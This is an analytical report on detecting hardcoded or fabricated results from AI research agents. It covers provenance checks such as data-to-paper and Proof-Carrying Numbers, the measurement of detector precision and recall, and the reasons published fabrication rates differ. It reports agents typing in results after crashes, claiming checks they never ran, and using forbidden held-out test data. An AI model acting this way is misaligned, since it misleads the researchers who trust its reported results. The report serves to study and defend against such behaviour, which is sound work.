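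Papers written in LaTeX can use macros, short commands that stand for a piece of text. A script writes a file with lines such as `\newcommand{\rsquared}{0.98}`, and the paper contains `\rsquared` wherever the number should appear. An agent could also type that file by hand, so the file needs its own check. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026), a paper on an algorithm for training neural networks, keeps a list of its claims and the result files that support them. A script rebuilds the macro file from the list, compares it with the published one, and rejects any macro in the paper that doesn't belong to an entry in the list.

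In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) applies the idea to chatbot answers. The model attaches each number to a structured claim about the data. The software that displays the answer then compares the number with the claim under a fixed rule, such as exact equality or correct rounding, and marks the number as verified only if it satisfies the rule. The model can't mark numbers as verified itself, and a number without a claim stays unmarked.

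Alfaqeeh and colleagues think that inserting values from result files would remove most of the misattribution they found. They didn't test this, but it seems likely for copying errors. An agent can still insert the wrong variable, such as the draft's R-squared in a sentence about the final data, or a standard deviation where a mean belongs. The document will then show the wrong value even after it updates.

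### data-to-paper

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) introduces data-to-paper, a system that links every number in a paper's results section to the code that produced it. The system takes a dataset and guides language models from choosing a hypothesis to writing the paper.

Before a model writes the results section, the system gives each number in the tables and other output a unique label. The model must link every number it writes to the right label. A separate program then checks that every number has a link and agrees with the value it links to. If it finds a problem, it sends the text back for correction.

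Sometimes the text needs a number that the code never printed, such as a percentage where the table has a fraction. The model can write a formula with an explanation, and the system calculates the value. All the formulas go into an appendix, where readers can inspect them. If a value is missing, the model is instructed to write "[unknown]" instead of guessing. The system abandons the whole paper if it finds that placeholder.

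In the finished document, a reader can click on a number to reach the table it came from, then the output file behind the table, then the lines of code that created the file. This is much more reliable than searching for matching values, because the system records each connection as it works instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

The links don't ensure that the analysis is correct. Ifargan and colleagues checked ten papers in which the system had chosen its own research question. The tables matched the analysis in all ten, but two papers contained serious mistakes: one had a wrong analysis, and the other drew conclusions that went beyond its correct analysis. When the system tried to reproduce a more complicated published study, nine out of ten attempts failed. These runs used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old, and the system hadn't yet added links to those papers, so the results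 don't show how much the links help.

If data-to-paper ran version B, the links would lead from the 0.98 in the text to the table, to the output file, and then to the code that wrote it. Every link would pass the program's check. A reader who followed the links would end up a few lines away from `r2 = 0.98`, but would still have to look for it.

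## How to measure a detector and read its rates

None of the checks described so far has measured precision and recall for hardcoded results alone. Measuring them requires a set of scripts with known faults. A tester can build one by planting faults in sound scripts, or by collecting scripts that agents wrote and having people label them.

### Planted faults

A tester can replace one line of a clean script with `r2 = 0.98` and then know exactly what a detector should flag in the altered copy. Fifty clean scripts and fifty altered copies are enough for rough estimates of precision, recall and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean scripts that the detector flags.

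But planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A single literal planted in a finished script is easy to find. When an agent hardcodes a result after a crash, it may also leave half of a working simulation, a fallback in an error handler, and a results file it wrote by hand. But agents sometimes label a made-up value as a placeholder, which a tester might not think to do.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested auditing models with planted errors. DiscoveryAgent is an AI research system that saves a report and a code snapshot for each step of its work, so that an audit agent can search them. The researchers gave it and two other AI systems the same task, classifying stars whose brightness varies, and took 50 claims from each system's final report. They altered 25 of each 50 to make the results look better, and did this five times with different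 selections. An auditing model then had to identify the altered claims and cite evidence from the system's records.

With GPT-5.6-Sol as the auditor, the average F1 score on DiscoveryAgent's records was 0.965, or about two mistakes per 50 claims. When the auditor had only the report, the score fell to 0.268, below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every claim. A score of 0.268 means it found roughly four to eight of the 25 altered claims.

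The auditors did worse with the other two systems' records, where the evidence was harder to find. In one claim, the researchers raised the reported share of data available in a particular colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the dataset summary pointed to another file that held the true value. In another, the researchers removed a warning that a system had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

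The score of 0.965 doesn't measure how well the auditor detects hardcoding. Queen and colleagues altered only the claims, so an auditor could find an error by comparing them with the unchanged code and records. The typed-in R-squared in version B agrees with the record, and the experiment included no planted case like that.

In a second experiment, eight people each had an hour to find errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. The paper described work by DiscoveryAgent, and the researchers had inserted errors that misrepresented its code or logs. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and they found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The other four also had the saved records and an audit agent, and they found an average of 3.5. The study's abstract reports this as 14 times as many, but the first group's average comes from one error found by one person.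 If that group had found one more, the ratio would have halved.

The reviewers with the audit agent reported 33 findings, of which 14 matched an inserted error. The other group reported 21, of which one matched. Some of the unmatched findings may be real errors that nobody planted, so 14 of 33 is only a lower limit on precision. An audit agent found an unplanted error in the same project when it traced some saved predictions to a download of held-out test data, which the system's instructions had forbidden.

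### Natural faults

Faults that agents produce on their own make a more realistic test, but people have to find them first. The easiest method is to check only the items that the detector flags, as Chen and colleagues did with FabScore. This measures precision but not recall, because nobody looks for the faults that the detector missed.

To estimate recall, people also have to label a random sample of the unflagged runs. Suppose a detector flags 120 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers confirm 90 of the flags. They then read 100 of the 880 unflagged runs and find three that contain hardcoding. At that rate, about 26 of the 880 contain hardcoding, so the detector found 90 of about 116 hardcoded runs, a recall of 77%. But three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 55% to 94%.

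Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled certified and uncertified numbers to test their checker, deliberately including more of the certified ones. The checker certified 49% of the traceable numbers in the raw labels, but only 35% after they weighted each label by how many numbers it represented.

Natural hardcoding may also be too rare to collect easily. *Into the Unknown*, by Lee and colleagues, reports two cases in 135 submissions. At that rate, someone would have to read nearly 700 submissions to find ten cases. Planted faults are probably the only practical way to estimate recall when cases are this rare, though a tester should still report results for planted and natural cases separately.

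### How the base rate changes precision

A detector's precision depends on the base rate, the share of runs that contain hardcoding. For example, if 100 of 800 runs (12.5%) contain hardcoding, a detector that catches 90% of them correctly flags 90 runs. If it also flags 16% of the 700 clean runs, that adds 112 false alarms, and only 90 of its 202 flags (45%) are correct. If it instead flags 2% of the clean runs, that adds 14 false alarms, and 90 of its 104 flags (87%) are correct.

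In general, for a base rate b, a recall r and a false-alarm rate a,

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)a)

The next table keeps the recall at 90% and changes the other two.

| Runs with hardcoding | Precision at 16% false alarms | Precision at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 98% |
| 12.5% | 45% | 87% |
| 1.5% | 8% | 41% |

Half of the claims in the DiscoveryAgent experiment were false, as in the top row. Even if a detector does well in such a test, most of its alarms can still be false when hardcoding is rare.

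The share of runs that a detector flags isn't the base rate either. In the illustration with 16% false alarms, the detector flags 25% of all runs, twice the share that contain hardcoding. If someone has measured r and a, the base rate can be estimated from the flagged share q:

b = (q − a) / (r − a)

Kohler and colleagues' auditing model did not rate 42 of 335 runs (12.5%) as clean. If all 42 were flagged for hardcoding and the model's recall was 90%, the true share would be about 12% with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and about 3% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Nobody has measured the model's recall or false-alarm rate for that audit, so the 12.5% can't be corrected.

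### Why published frequencies differ

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported the earliest and highest published figure, with coding agents producing fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. The benchmark has 201 machine-learning research tasks, but the paper tested a coding agent's experiments on only ten of them, and the 80% is eight of those ten. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The agent was Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now a very old model.

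The benchmark's AI judge concluded that the results in those eight tasks came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. In one example, the agent couldn't get its experiment to run and generated simulated results. A human reviewer noticed that the R-squared scores were unrealistic, and the judge found the problem in the code. The researchers compared the judge's ratings of qualities such as clarity and soundness with those of ten human experts, but good agreement on those ratings doesn't show how accurately the judge detects invented results. In a separate analysis of faked results and other errors, people checked only the evidence that AI judges had flagged.

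| Study | Count | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (MLR-Bench) | 8 of 10 | 80% | Tasks with results from synthetic or placeholder data |
| Kohler and colleagues | 42 of 335 | 12.5% | Runs not rated clean, possibly including some with too little evidence |
| Chen and colleagues (FabScore) | About 524 of 6,978 | 7.5% | Claims for which simulated or hardcoded values replaced part of an experiment |
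| Lee and colleagues | 2 of 135 | 1.5% | Submissions that present hardcoded results as computed |

These percentages have different denominators. If five of ten papers each contain one typed-in number among 50, then 50% of the papers but only 1% of the numbers are affected. FabScore found fabrications in 0.4% of the claims and 10% of the papers from FARS, one of the research systems it audited. False alarms also accumulate over a paper. If a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each clean claim, independently of the others, it has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one in a clean paper with 50 claims.

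The definitions differ too. MLR-Bench and FabScore count simulated data or experiments together with typed-in results. *Into the Unknown* has a separate category for hardcoded results, but its judge could also record a made-up number under another category, such as numbers that contradict the evidence (85 submissions) or false claims of completed work (68).

The agents also had different opportunities and reasons to hardcode. Those in the study by Kohler and colleagues had real data and a blank table to fill in, while the one in MLR-Bench had to build and run experiments for a new research proposal. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents had no time limit and were told to trace every number to a log, and the researchers could relaunch them up to five times to finish incomplete work. The two submissions with hardcoded results came from Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, both open-weight models, but two cases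 are too few to rank models.

The drop from 80% in 2025 to 1.5% in 2026 therefore doesn't measure progress, although newer agents may well hardcode less. Even for one system, the figures vary between studies. FabScore found fabrications in half of the 30 papers it examined from MLR-Agent, the research system built for MLR-Bench. A fair comparison would run one detector, with one definition, on different agents doing the same tasks.

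### What a flag should contain

A flag for hardcoding should identify the reported number, the line of code that set it, and the point where the number can no longer be traced to the data. A person should then confirm the flag by reading the code, or a rerun should show that the number doesn't change when it should. The complete record for version B might look like this.

```
reported   R2 = 0.98, in the results table
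code       regression.py, line 11: r2 = 0.98
path       print <- r2 <- 0.98   (x and y not used)
rerun      with 3 and 5 swapped in y, slope changes to 1.00
           R2 stays at 0.98 (correct value 0.50)
verdict    hardcoded
```

The changed slope serves as the control.

Human confirmation can also remove mistaken flags. During the DiscoveryAgent review, an audit agent flagged a statistical inconsistency in the paper. After a reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper's number, the agent distinguished the two quantities it had confused and withdrew the flag.

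Sometimes a flag has no line of code to cite. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes a report in which an agent claimed to have checked its findings against a catalogue of 30 statements about environment in one historical text and 14 about heredity in another. No code produced either count. The flag quotes the claim and notes that the code instead contained ten and eleven features that the agent had scored by hand. It also notes that the word "robustness" appeared in the log only while the agent was drafting the report. A model that graded the report had given it full marks on every dimension.

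When the auditor finds no code that produces the number, the flag should list the files and logs searched, because the number could have been computed in a file that nobody saved.

An auditor therefore needs a separate verdict for insufficient evidence. The auditor should give Version C this verdict if they have the script but no record of whether scikit-learn was installed when the agent ran it.

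Published rates should also keep these undecided cases separate. FabScore's fabrication rate was 21.2% across all claims, but about 30% among the claims it could decide.

A flag should not include a guess about the agent's intentions. The auditor can report what the session log shows, for example that an experiment crashed, that the agent then typed in a number, and that its instructions prohibited this. In MLR-Bench, Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern and suggested, as a hypothesis, that the agent prioritizes output that looks complete over valid results.
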